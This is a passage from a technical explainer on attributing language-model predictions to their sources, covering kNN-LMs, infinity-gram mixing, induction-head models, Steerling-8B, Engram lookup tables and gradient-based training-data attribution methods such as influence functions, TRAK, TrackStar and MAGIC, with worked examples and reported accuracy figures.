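Suppose the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 2, and the tokens that followed them are "sat", "sat" and "ran". Their raw weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, and dividing by their total gives 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The neighbours therefore give "sat" a probability of 0.79 and "ran" 0.21. If the network gives "sat" 0.40 and λ is 0.25, the final probability of "sat" is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 0.50.

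On WikiText-103, a standard corpus of 103 million Wikipedia tokens, the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although it held only text the network had already trained on. Mixing in an ordinary n-gram model lowered perplexity by only 0.2. Most of the gain therefore depends on finding contexts that are similar but not identical.

A larger datastore helped even more. A network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens had 15.17. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave the first network a datastore of all 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. This result is attractive to an auditor because it suggests that builders could keep most of a model's text in a datastore where every entry can be located.

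### How much of a prediction has a source

Since the mixing formula is a sum, the final probability of "sat" divides exactly:

| Where the probability comes from | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour at distance 1 | 0.144 | 29% |
| Neighbour at distance 2 | 0.053 | 11% |
| Neural network | 0.300 | 60% |

About 60% of the prediction has no named source. The rest is the traceable share:

traceable share = λ × P_kNN(w) / P(w)

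Khandelwal and colleagues published several cases in which the neighbours predicted the right token much better than the network did. At a λ of 0.25, the best setting for this corpus, these are the traceable shares:

| End of the context | Next token | Neighbours | Network | Mixed | Traceable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people gather at memorials to | honour | 0.995 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 93% |
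| a significant impact on the | development | 0.998 | 0.124 | 0.34 | 73% |
| In age, it (a mushroom) | develops | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 60% |
| Micaela in Bizet's | Carmen | 0.624 | 0.167 | 0.28 | 55% |
| the PopMart Tour of 1997– | 1998 | 0.959 | 0.503 | 0.62 | 39% |

The "honour" prediction can be traced to its source almost as well as an n-gram model's. Nearly all the weight falls on one stored passage about Anzac Day that is almost word for word the same as the test passage, so an auditor can name it as the source. In the PopMart case, a stored passage about the same U2 tour carries most of the neighbours' weight, but the network alone gave "1998" a probability of 0.503. Naming that passage as the source would leave out 61% of the prediction.

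These examples are favourable. A token that follows none of the neighbours has a traceable share of zero, and at any moment this is true of nearly the whole vocabulary. *Memory Decoder* (2025) notes that the neighbours typically give a non-zero probability to only two or three of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Raising λ increases the traceable share. With λ at 0.65, the traceable share of "sat" goes from 40% to 79%. Khandelwal and colleagues found that this setting worked best when a network trained on Wikipedia predicted novels using a datastore of books. But that network predicted novels poorly on its own. The datastore lowered its perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, whereas a network trained on books reached 11.89 without one.

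### Whether the neighbours explain the prediction

Within the traceable share, each position that a kNN-LM lists adds a known amount to the probability, as in an n-gram model, but readers can't see the reason for that amount. The amount depends on how close two vectors are, and the vectors come from a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. In an n-gram model, a passage counts because it contains the same words as the prompt, which anyone can see.

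In the "development" example, several stored passages contain the words "impact on the". One of them, about the rugby player Joseph Warbrick, gets a weight of 0.998, and the next gets 0.00012. This choice is sensible because the test passage is about Warbrick's team, and counting occurrences of "impact on the" could not have produced it. But a reader can only judge the choice after the fact, because each stored vector summarises at least 1,536 tokens of earlier text and does not record which of those tokens made the two passages match.

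The weights, like the softmax in a neural model, don't show how strong the evidence is. Distances of 101, 102 and 102 give the same weights as 1, 2 and 2, so an auditor has to look at the distances themselves.

A more serious doubt is whether the gain comes from the stored passages at all. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, noticed that a kNN-LM takes its search vectors from a slightly earlier point in the network than the vectors used for the network's own predictions. They removed the datastore, trained a second grid of output weights on those earlier vectors, with one row per vocabulary token, and mixed its predictions with the original ones. Perplexity was 21.75 for the network alone, 19.10 with a datastore, and 20.35 with the extra grid in place of the datastore. By their estimate, the extra grid recovers about 55% of the datastore's gain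 without retrieving anything.

So a good part of the benefit comes from averaging two predictions made from different vectors inside the same network. An auditor can still see exactly how much each retrieved passage contributed to a kNN-LM's prediction, but can't infer that the model would have predicted much worse without those passages. Deleting an entry also doesn't remove whatever the network learned from the same passage in training.

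Xu, Alon and Neubig also found that an approximate search, which misses some of the true nearest neighbours, improved perplexity by about 2.6% over an exact search. They suggest that the search errors keep the model from fitting the stored text too closely. Retrieving the most similar passages therefore does not quite give the best predictions.

### Text generation and reasoning

Lower perplexity did not improve the text that kNN-LMs generated. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested a small GPT-2 model with a datastore that lowered its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. Given the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, the model generated the next 150 with and without the datastore. Automatic measures of quality showed no consistent improvement with the datastore. Three professional English teachers and editors then compared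 45 pairs of continuations each, and preferred the version without the datastore 51% of the time.

The datastore raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in 58%. Average perplexity can still improve because the increases are large and the decreases small. If the correct token is not among the neighbours, mixing multiplies its probability by 0.75, which adds 0.29 to the loss. In the "honour" case, mixing raises the probability from 0.025 to 0.27, which reduces the loss by 2.4. One success of that size outweighs eight failures in the average, but the model has to choose every token when it generates text.

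The 58% also limits traceability. Mixing lowers a token's probability only when the neighbours give it less probability than the network does, and the traceable share is then below λ. So for most tokens of ordinary Wikipedia text, the listed passages supplied less than a quarter of the probability.

Retrieval also got worse as the model wrote more. The neighbours' predictions became more spread out and agreed less with the network's. Wang and colleagues think this is because the search depended more and more on the model's own text, which drifted away from the stored Wikipedia articles. They tested only Wikipedia text and datastores of about 100 million tokens, and their models were so weak that the evaluators found 37% of the choices difficult. A stronger model might give a clearer result in either direction.

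Researchers disagree about which tokens a datastore helps predict. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded from examples that it helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts. *kNNProxy* (2026) cites later evidence that it helps mainly with frequent tokens and little with rare ones.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested larger models on 22 datasets: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One datastore held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another held 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Each lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other kind. Here are some of the accuracy scores for Llama 3 8B with the general datastore:

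| Task | Alone (%) | With datastore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CB (does one sentence follow from another?) | 64.3 | 71.4 |
| RTE (the same kind of question) | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| Customer reviews (positive or negative?) | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from two articles) | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.9 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.7 | 44.3 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that a datastore helps with tasks that depend on recognising patterns and hurts reasoning. Scores fall fairly consistently across the reasoning tasks, but many of the differences are a point or less, and scores on the two entailment tests in the table moved in opposite directions.

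The examples of errors are more informative for an auditor. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. With the datastore it answered Asda, because one of the neighbours was a news story about opening hours in which "Asda" followed the words "Supermarket giant". An auditor can easily trace the wrong answer to that story and see why it was a poor match, which would not be possible if the model alone had made the error.

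To find out whether poor search was to blame, Geng and colleagues put the test questions and answers into the datastore, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. On HotpotQA it rose only from 25.1% to 49.9%, so the model still got about half the questions wrong even when it had the answer. Geng and colleagues also searched for the value of λ that made correct answers on both tests most probable with the ordinary general datastore. It was close to zero, so the best setting for these tasks has almost no traceable share. Datastores of many billions of tokens, or larger models, might do better, but they lacked the computing power to try them.

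### Successors that drop the stored text

A kNN-LM also needs a great deal of storage. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the datastore for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with the smallest GPT-2 model, because it stores a vector for every token. To avoid this, the paper trains a compact network to take a context vector and directly output the probabilities that the neighbours would have given. *Memory Decoder* describes a similar pretrained memory that developers can attach to different language models.

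These designs save storage and time, but they lose the list of neighbours that made the kNN-LM interesting to an auditor. The imitation has no neighbours, so its traceable share is zero. This is reasonable for the developers, who wanted better predictions and saw the list as a by-product. The result of Xu, Alon and Neubig had already suggested that much of the gain would remain without it.

Other recent work uses the kNN-LM as a tool. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses the kNN-LM's search to attribute single output tokens to parts of the context, and *kNNProxy* adapts it to detect AI-written text. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) tests whether a datastore helps GPT-2 models with the grammar of sentences that contain rare words.

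### Mixing ∞-gram counts with a neural model

Mixing a neural model with counts instead of neighbours removes the opaque vectors from the traceable part. Liu and colleagues did this with their ∞-gram model, which predicts from the longest ending of the prompt found in the corpus:

P(w) = λ × P_∞(w) + (1 − λ) × P_neural(w)

They tuned two values of λ, one for contexts with only one continuation in the corpus and one for all others, because predictions from a single continuation are more often right. The traceable share has the same formula as before. Its sources are exact matches, so anyone with the corpus can find them, count them and see why they matched.

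Adding n-gram counts from 1.8 trillion tokens lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 70B from 4.65 to 3.95 on held-out text from the Pile. The counts lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 5.43 to 4.42, below the 70B model's 4.65 without them. Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier reduced perplexity by only 0.2 with n-grams, but their corpus had 103 million tokens.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with a kNN-LM on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on permissively licensed text. On Wikipedia articles, the ∞-gram lowered the model's perplexity from about 20 to 11.8, and the kNN-LM lowered it to 14.5. The comparison favours the ∞-gram because it had 360 billion tokens to search, while the kNN-LM datastores had at most 1.2 billion. However, the ∞-gram needs only seven bytes per token, which makes searching a corpus of that size practical.

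The gains were smaller when the network had been trained on the text that supplied the counts. Counts from the Pile closed 34% of the gap between GPT-2's perplexity and a perfect score of 1, but only 16% of the gap for GPT-Neo, a model of similar size trained on the Pile.

In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing might not help with open-ended writing and could harm it. The ∞-gram model sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token, and the text then goes off topic. They give no figures, but the formula explains how this can happen. Suppose that the longest match has a single continuation, that it is wrong and that λ is 0.25. A program that samples from the mixture will then write the wrong token at least a quarter of the time, however low the probability the network gives it. Perplexity barely reflects this problem, because the right token loses only a quarter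 of its probability.

### The Generalized Induction-Head Model

A model that avoids mixing can have a source for every prediction. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) built one in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*. They started with the ∞-gram model and added a hand-made induction head, which searches the prompt. Their 2024 preprint, *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, gives the details under the model's earlier name, Induction-Gram.

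For each token, the model looks for the longest exact match to the end of the prompt, both in a reference corpus and earlier in the prompt. If the longer match has at least eight or nine tokens (the threshold depends on the tokenizer), the model predicts from the counts of the tokens that follow it. In a tie, it uses the match in the prompt.

If neither match is long enough, the model turns to fuzzy matching within the prompt. It slides a window over the earlier text and compares each stretch with the current one, using vectors from a small transformer of three or four layers. Each stretch adds a fractional count to the token that followed it:

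fractional count = e^(−(1 − similarity) / 0.1)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. An exact match therefore counts as 1, and a stretch with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37. Suppose "sat" follows an exact match and a stretch with a similarity of 0.9, and "ran" follows another such stretch. Then "sat" gets 1.37/1.74 = 0.79, the same as in the kNN-LM example. Here, though, no neural probability is mixed in afterwards, so the whole 0.79 comes from listed positions.

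Kim and colleagues' claim that their model stays completely interpretable while it predicts is true only of the counting. The small transformer learned to judge similarity by imitating a large language model, and its judgments are no better explained than the distances in a kNN-LM. In Liu and colleagues' test on the Pile, half of the ∞-gram matches were six tokens or shorter, which is below the threshold in Kim and colleagues' model. If that is typical, most predictions come from fuzzy matches in the prompt, and their listed sources include nothing from the reference corpus, where an auditor of training data would look.

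The preprint reports how often each model's top prediction was the actual next token. With 383 billion tokens of the Pile as the reference corpus, the percentages were:

| Test text | ∞-gram alone | With the induction head | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM (a small corpus that includes speech to children) | 33.5 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 39.3 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
| The Pile | 49.2 | 50.3 | 64.4 |

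The induction head helped a lot when the test text was unlike the reference corpus. The headline gain of up to 25 percentage points comes from such a case, with a smaller reference corpus. When the corpus was large and similar to the test text, the induction head added about one point or made results slightly worse. The remaining gap to Llama 2 7B was 13 to 19 points. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the gap to current models is probably wider.

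Part of the gap arises because fuzzy matching can only predict a token that has already appeared in the prompt. The model therefore can't introduce a new word when there is no long exact match.

### What Steerling-8B traces

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, made a much broader claim when it released an 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026. Its launch post, *Steerling-8B: The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model*, said the model could trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to the training data that "drove the output". The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, makes a weaker claim about training data, under the heading "Similarity not causation".

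Steerling traces its predictions to concepts as part of its computation. Before it predicts, it rewrites its context vector as a sum of vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that it found during training, and a remainder. A token's score is a linear function of this vector, so the score is exactly the sum of the contributions of each concept and the remainder. On held-out text, the concepts supplied over 84% of the total.

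Tracing to training data happens separately, after the model has written its answer:

1. While preparing the training data, a different and much smaller model turned about 11 billion chunks of it into vectors, which Guide Labs stored in an index.
2. A program splits Steerling's answer into chunks, runs each one through Steerling again and averages the resulting vectors.
3. A small network converts this average into the kind of vector that the index contains.
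4. The program returns the training chunks whose vectors are most similar.

Guide Labs' Steerling would write exactly the same answers if its index were deleted, unlike a kNN-LM, whose predictions depend on its datastore. Steerling's retrieved passages therefore contribute nothing in the n-gram sense, and their traceable share is zero. They are search results like OLMoTrace's, but chosen for similar meaning instead of identical wording.

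The Guide Labs report acknowledges this, calling the search a scalable proxy for influence and not a causal account. But it also says that similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed when the search uses the same encoder as the prediction. The method doesn't clearly meet this condition, because the vectors in the index come from another model and only the learned conversion connects the two models.

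The only accuracy figure for the search comes from a test in which Guide Labs searched for 1,000 chunks already in the index. The right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This result shows that compressing the index did little damage, but it doesn't test the conversion or show whether the retrieved chunks affected what the model wrote.

Another objection to the concept labels is that training a model to match them could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't determine its outputs. The linear step partly addresses this, since changing a concept's activation changes the token scores by a known amount. But an activation may carry information that its label leaves out, a problem known as concept leakage. The report gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The transformer that sets each concept's activation is also as opaque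 as any other transformer.

### Looking up learned vectors with n-grams

Some of the newest large models use lookup, but lookup alone does not make a model auditable. In January 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Engram, a memory in which a neural model looks up entries by n-gram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). The idea spread quickly, and *NGM* (2026) lists several related designs, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and LongCat-Flash-Lite.

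At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, treating variants such as "The" and "the" as the same. *Memory Grafting* (2026) explains that there are too many possible n-grams to list, so Engram uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn an n-gram into a row number in a table. Each row holds a vector of learned numbers. The model joins the vectors it retrieves, and a gate multiplies them by a number that depends on the context vector. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes how the gate opens for names and fixed phrases and suppresses retrieved memory that conflicts with the context. The result enters the network's calculation at two of its layers.

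In the original 27-billion-parameter model, these tables held 5.7 billion parameters. In the later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), they hold 196 billion, and the n-grams are up to four tokens long. That model reads 48 rows for each token of text, 24 in each of the two layers.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so anyone with the hash functions can work out exactly which rows a prediction used. An auditor with access to the model could also set those rows to zero and see what changes. The original Engram models also use only some of their other parameters for each token, but an auditor has to run the network to find out which.

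But the rows contain no positions in the corpus. Training adjusts them step by step like any other parameters, without recording which passage caused which change. An auditor with the corpus could list the places where "the cat" occurs, but could not work out how much each one contributed.

Different n-grams also share rows. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size in the original Engram models, there are about 16 billion possible token pairs. A table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 16 million rows, so roughly 1,000 possible pairs would share each row. The model reads eight tables for each n-gram length, so two n-grams are unlikely to share all their rows, but any single row may reflect text unrelated to the prompt.

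Google's published n-gram tables didn't record where each n-gram occurred either, but anyone with the same web pages could have reproduced the counts. An outsider could reproduce an Engram vector only by retraining the entire model.

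## Estimating which training documents changed an output

Retraining a neural model without a document is the surest way to measure the effect of removing it, but doing this for each of the hundreds of millions of documents in a large corpus would take too much computation. Training-data attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining. They use the model's gradients to score each document by its estimated causal effect on a particular output, whereas text search finds documents that resemble the output.

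### Removing a document and reweighting it

Most of the methods calculate how fast the output changes when a document's weight in training changes slightly. They then estimate the effect of removing the document by assuming that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

The four documents show how this can go wrong. Three of them contain "the cat", followed by "sat" in D1 and D3 and by "ran" in D2. If D1 counts as 1 + w documents, then

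P(sat | the cat) = (2 + w) / (3 + w)

At w = 0, this probability rises by 1/9 per unit of weight. Removing D1 sets w to −1, so at that rate the probability would fall by 0.111. The actual fall, from 2/3 to 1/2, is larger (0.167) because the curve gets steeper as D1's weight shrinks.

Developers also replace whole mixtures, for example by training on twice as much code and half as much news. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat removal, reweighting and mixture replacement as different experiments, and warn that an estimate for one does not justify a conclusion about another.

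### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a formula from classical statistics into deep learning. The influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had more or less weight. The derivation is short:

1. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n documents. At the minimum, the documents' gradients add up to zero.
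2. Giving document z a little extra weight, ε, adds ε × gradient(z) to the balance, so the old parameters no longer minimise the loss.
3. The parameters have to move until the gradients balance again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, H, is a table that records this curvature by giving, for every pair of parameters, how much the gradient for one changes as the other moves.
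4. Dividing by the curvature gives the movement. For a table, this means multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹:

change in parameters ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × gradient(z)

5. Each document has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Combining the movement with the gradient of the output's loss gives the estimated removal effect:

change in the output's loss ≈ (1/n) × gradient(output) · H⁻¹ × gradient(z)

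The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions in two lists and adds the results. The estimate is large if the document and the output pull the parameters in the same direction, and if moving them that way does little to worsen the model's fit to the other documents.

A count-based model is a good check because its removal effects are known exactly. For the context "the cat", the only parameter is p, the probability of "sat". The loss is −ln p on a document with "sat" and −ln(1 − p) on one with "ran", and the average is lowest at p = 2/3. At that point D1's gradient is −1/p = −1.5, and the curvature is 1/(p × (1 − p)) = 4.5. Removing D1 should therefore change p by 1/3 × (−1.5)/4.5 = −0.111, which is the figure that the reweighting curve gave. The table compares the estimate with the truth for this corpus and for one with a hundred times as many examples:

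| "Sat" after "the cat" | Before | After removing one, exact | After removing one, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.666667 | 0.500000 | 0.555556 |
| 200 of 300 | 0.666667 | 0.665552 | 0.665556 |

The error is less than 0.000004 with 300 examples, but with three the estimate misses a third of the effect. So even when all its assumptions hold, the formula is least accurate when a prediction depends on only a few documents, and those are often the cases an auditor most wants to examine.

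Koh and Liang ran the same kind of check on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 55,000 images. They removed images one at a time, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

### What breaks in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A language model violates both assumptions, although the digit classifier satisfies them.

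A retrained network may settle in a different minimum, which the formula cannot predict. The curvature can also be close to zero or negative in some directions. Dividing by a curvature of 0.01 multiplies the estimate by 100, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses its sign. Researchers usually correct for this by damping, which means adding a constant to the curvature. Adding 0.1 reduces the factor of 100 to about 9, but the estimates then depend partly on the constant the researcher chose.

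Developers also stop training long before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradients don't add up to zero and the first step of the derivation fails. Because the formula uses only the final parameters, it gives a document the same score whether the document appeared in the first batch or the last, although later training may have strengthened or erased its effect.

The size of the Hessian is another problem. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 61 petabytes, and the formula also requires inverting the matrix.

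Early criticism of influence functions came from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022). Later researchers cite both papers for the finding that the estimates correlate only moderately with the results of retraining. They also cite the second for the point that, in a neural network, the usual calculation may measure something other than the effect of removing training data.

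### Following the gradients through training

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian altogether. When a model trains on a document, the update moves the parameters against the document's gradient. If the output's gradient points the same way, the same update also lowers the loss on the output. TracIn adds up this effect over several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

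score = sum over checkpoints of step size × gradient(document) · gradient(output)

Suppose a model has two parameters, and at one checkpoint the document's gradient is (2, 1) and the output's is (1, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so with a step size of 0.1, training on the document lowers the output's loss by about 0.1. The method can be applied before training finishes, and it uses information from different stages of training. But it doesn't account for how later updates change the effects of earlier ones.

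### Shrinking the Hessian and the gradients

EK-FAC uses an approximation of the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers and replaces the full table of curvature within each layer with two much smaller tables, one for the numbers that enter the layer and one for the gradients that come back to it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million in total. The method then corrects the estimated curvature along each of the main directions that the small tables define. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with a previous record of 300 million.

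The size of the gradients is another problem. Each document's gradient has one number per model parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. The result is a much shorter list of numbers, and dot products between these lists approximate those between the full gradients. TRAK also estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.

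Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that TRAK broke down on a large collection. They scored methods by the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if a correct sentence comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. TRAK scored 0.401 when it had only 300 distracting sentences to contend with, and 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million. Their own method, TrackStar, makes several corrections:

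- It divides each number in a gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size, so that a few parameters with huge gradients don't dominate the score. It does this before compression, because afterwards the parameters are mixed together.
- It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. For the 365 million documents in its corpus, this comes to about 48 terabytes at two bytes per number.
- It estimates the curvature from a mixture of training documents and test questions. This plays down about 1,000 directions that the questions have in common, such as those that reflect the wording "is located in the following country". Otherwise, documents that merely resemble the question's template rise to the top.
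- It scales every gradient to the same length. Without this, unusual documents with very large gradients appear near the top of the list for almost any output.

### Unrolling the training run

None of these methods fully accounts for what happens after the model reads a document. Each later update can shrink or magnify the disturbance that the document caused. In a one-parameter model trained by plain gradient descent, every later step multiplies the disturbance by

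1 − step size × curvature

If each step multiplies the disturbance by 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. With negative curvature, the factor is greater than 1 and the disturbance grows.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates this effect exactly for the whole of training. It starts from the finished model and goes backwards through the updates. At each update, it calculates how the weights of the documents in that batch affected the output, then carries the output's gradient back to the parameters as they were before the update. Adding up a document's effects across the updates gives the exact rate at which the output changes with that document's weight. The result is still a rate, so it can be wrong in the same way as the estimate for D1.

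MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so its score predicts how one specific model would have behaved with different training data. Other methods can at best predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, because training is random. MAGIC's prediction is closer to what an auditor of a released model needs, but it requires the training records. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that examining each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

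A cheaper unrolled method can be accurate if its formula matches the training procedure. Earlier versions assumed plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that remembers recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, identify this mismatch as the main error that comes from misdescribing the training procedure. To measure it, they left an example out of the one update that used it, replayed the rest of training, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. Here are the rank correlations, where 1 means that the predicted order is exactly right and 0 is chance:

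| Model and step size | Assuming plain gradient descent | Allowing for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helps in every case, but for the Llama model the step size matters just as much. Larger steps move the parameters further from where the straight-line estimate is valid, and the errors build up over a long run.

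### How researchers test the scores

The main test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To calculate it, researchers take these steps:

1. They choose many random subsets of the training data to leave out, for example 1% each time.
2. They retrain the model without each subset and record the loss on the output.
3. They predict the same losses by adding up the scores of the documents in each subset.
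4. They calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

An LDS of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Because LDS compares only the order, a method can have a perfect LDS and still get the size of every effect wrong.

The LDS needs dozens or hundreds of training runs, which Chang and colleagues call intractable for full-scale pre-training. They used a tail-patch test instead. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single high-scoring document and measured the change in the probability of the answer, then averaged the changes for the top ten documents. Each test takes a single update, so it is feasible for any model a developer can train. But it measures the effect of training on a document again at the end, rather than the effect of leaving it out of training. If the model already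 learned a fact from a document early in training, another step on that document may have no effect.

*STRIDE* (2026) reports the largest LDS test of pre-training among recent work. It used 256 subsets of the training data for each of four model sizes, up to 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens. For the largest model, a baseline that compares the model's internal representations of texts had an LDS of only 0.07. The paper's method did better than all earlier methods and took 9.9 hours to calculate its scores.

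### How accurate the scores are

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a free software library for attribution, compared four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (that is, gave the finished model some further training), retrained it 400 times on reduced data, and averaged the LDS over 50 test passages:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC (exact unrolling) | 0.98 |
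| SOURCE (approximate unrolling in a few segments) | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

The methods that scale best are the least accurate here. Compression probably makes TrackStar somewhat less accurate, but EK-FAC used full gradients and still did poorly. Ilyas and Engstrom report a similar gap for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B. When they left out random sets of 1% of the fine-tuning data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's score fell when they left out as much as 20%.

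These results cover only the fine-tuning data, which a model reads in a fairly short run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. MAGIC failed on a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps. The gradient it carries backwards grew by at least 0.4% per step, or about 10^53-fold over the whole run, which is more than the usual 32-bit number format can hold. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which was not distinguishable from chance.

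MAGIC was accurate over short stretches of training. In four 100-step windows, with a model of 152 million parameters, the typical LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. But the rankings of individual blocks of text were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. So even an accurate score applies to only one training run, and a second model trained on the same corpus might give the same answer because of different documents.

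The types of text, however, were consistent across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were always over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues then deleted each type in turn and continued training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

Tests that don't retrain the model give mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone. Three gradient methods for finding the training example with the most influence on a harmful answer picked a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time, while comparing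 the model's internal representations did so 97.7% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' poor results to errors in approximating the Hessian and unfinished training, and also argue that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

They assume that the harmful examples were the influential ones. That is clearly right for the 20 as a group, but they did not remove examples one at a time to check that each mattered more than every harmless one. Results also depend heavily on the method and task. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) tested how well several methods could find 66 toxic examples among 10,000. On a measure where random guessing would score 0.007 and a perfect ranking 1, the gradient method LESS scored 0.66, comparing representations scored 0.40, and DataInf, one of the three methods Li and colleagues had tested, scored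 0.15. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether gradient methods beat the word-matching formula BM25.

### Whether removing high-scoring text changes the model

A more demanding test is to delete the documents with the highest scores and train again. Coalson, Bae and colleagues did this in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) with a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text, using EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic outputs. According to Matlin and colleagues, deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse.

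Some documents had scored highly because they shared ordinary function words with toxic text or contained a stray token with an extreme score. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens and subtracted the influence on harmless text. During training, they penalised the model for learning the densest clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. In models of up to a billion parameters, this reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, with little loss of fluency.

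This is good evidence that the token scores can locate toxic passages. It is weaker evidence about the effects of deletion, because a penalty pushes the model away from a token, while deletion only stops the model from learning it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to edit, but they did not reliably predict the effect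 of changing an example's weight, which is what the formula estimates.

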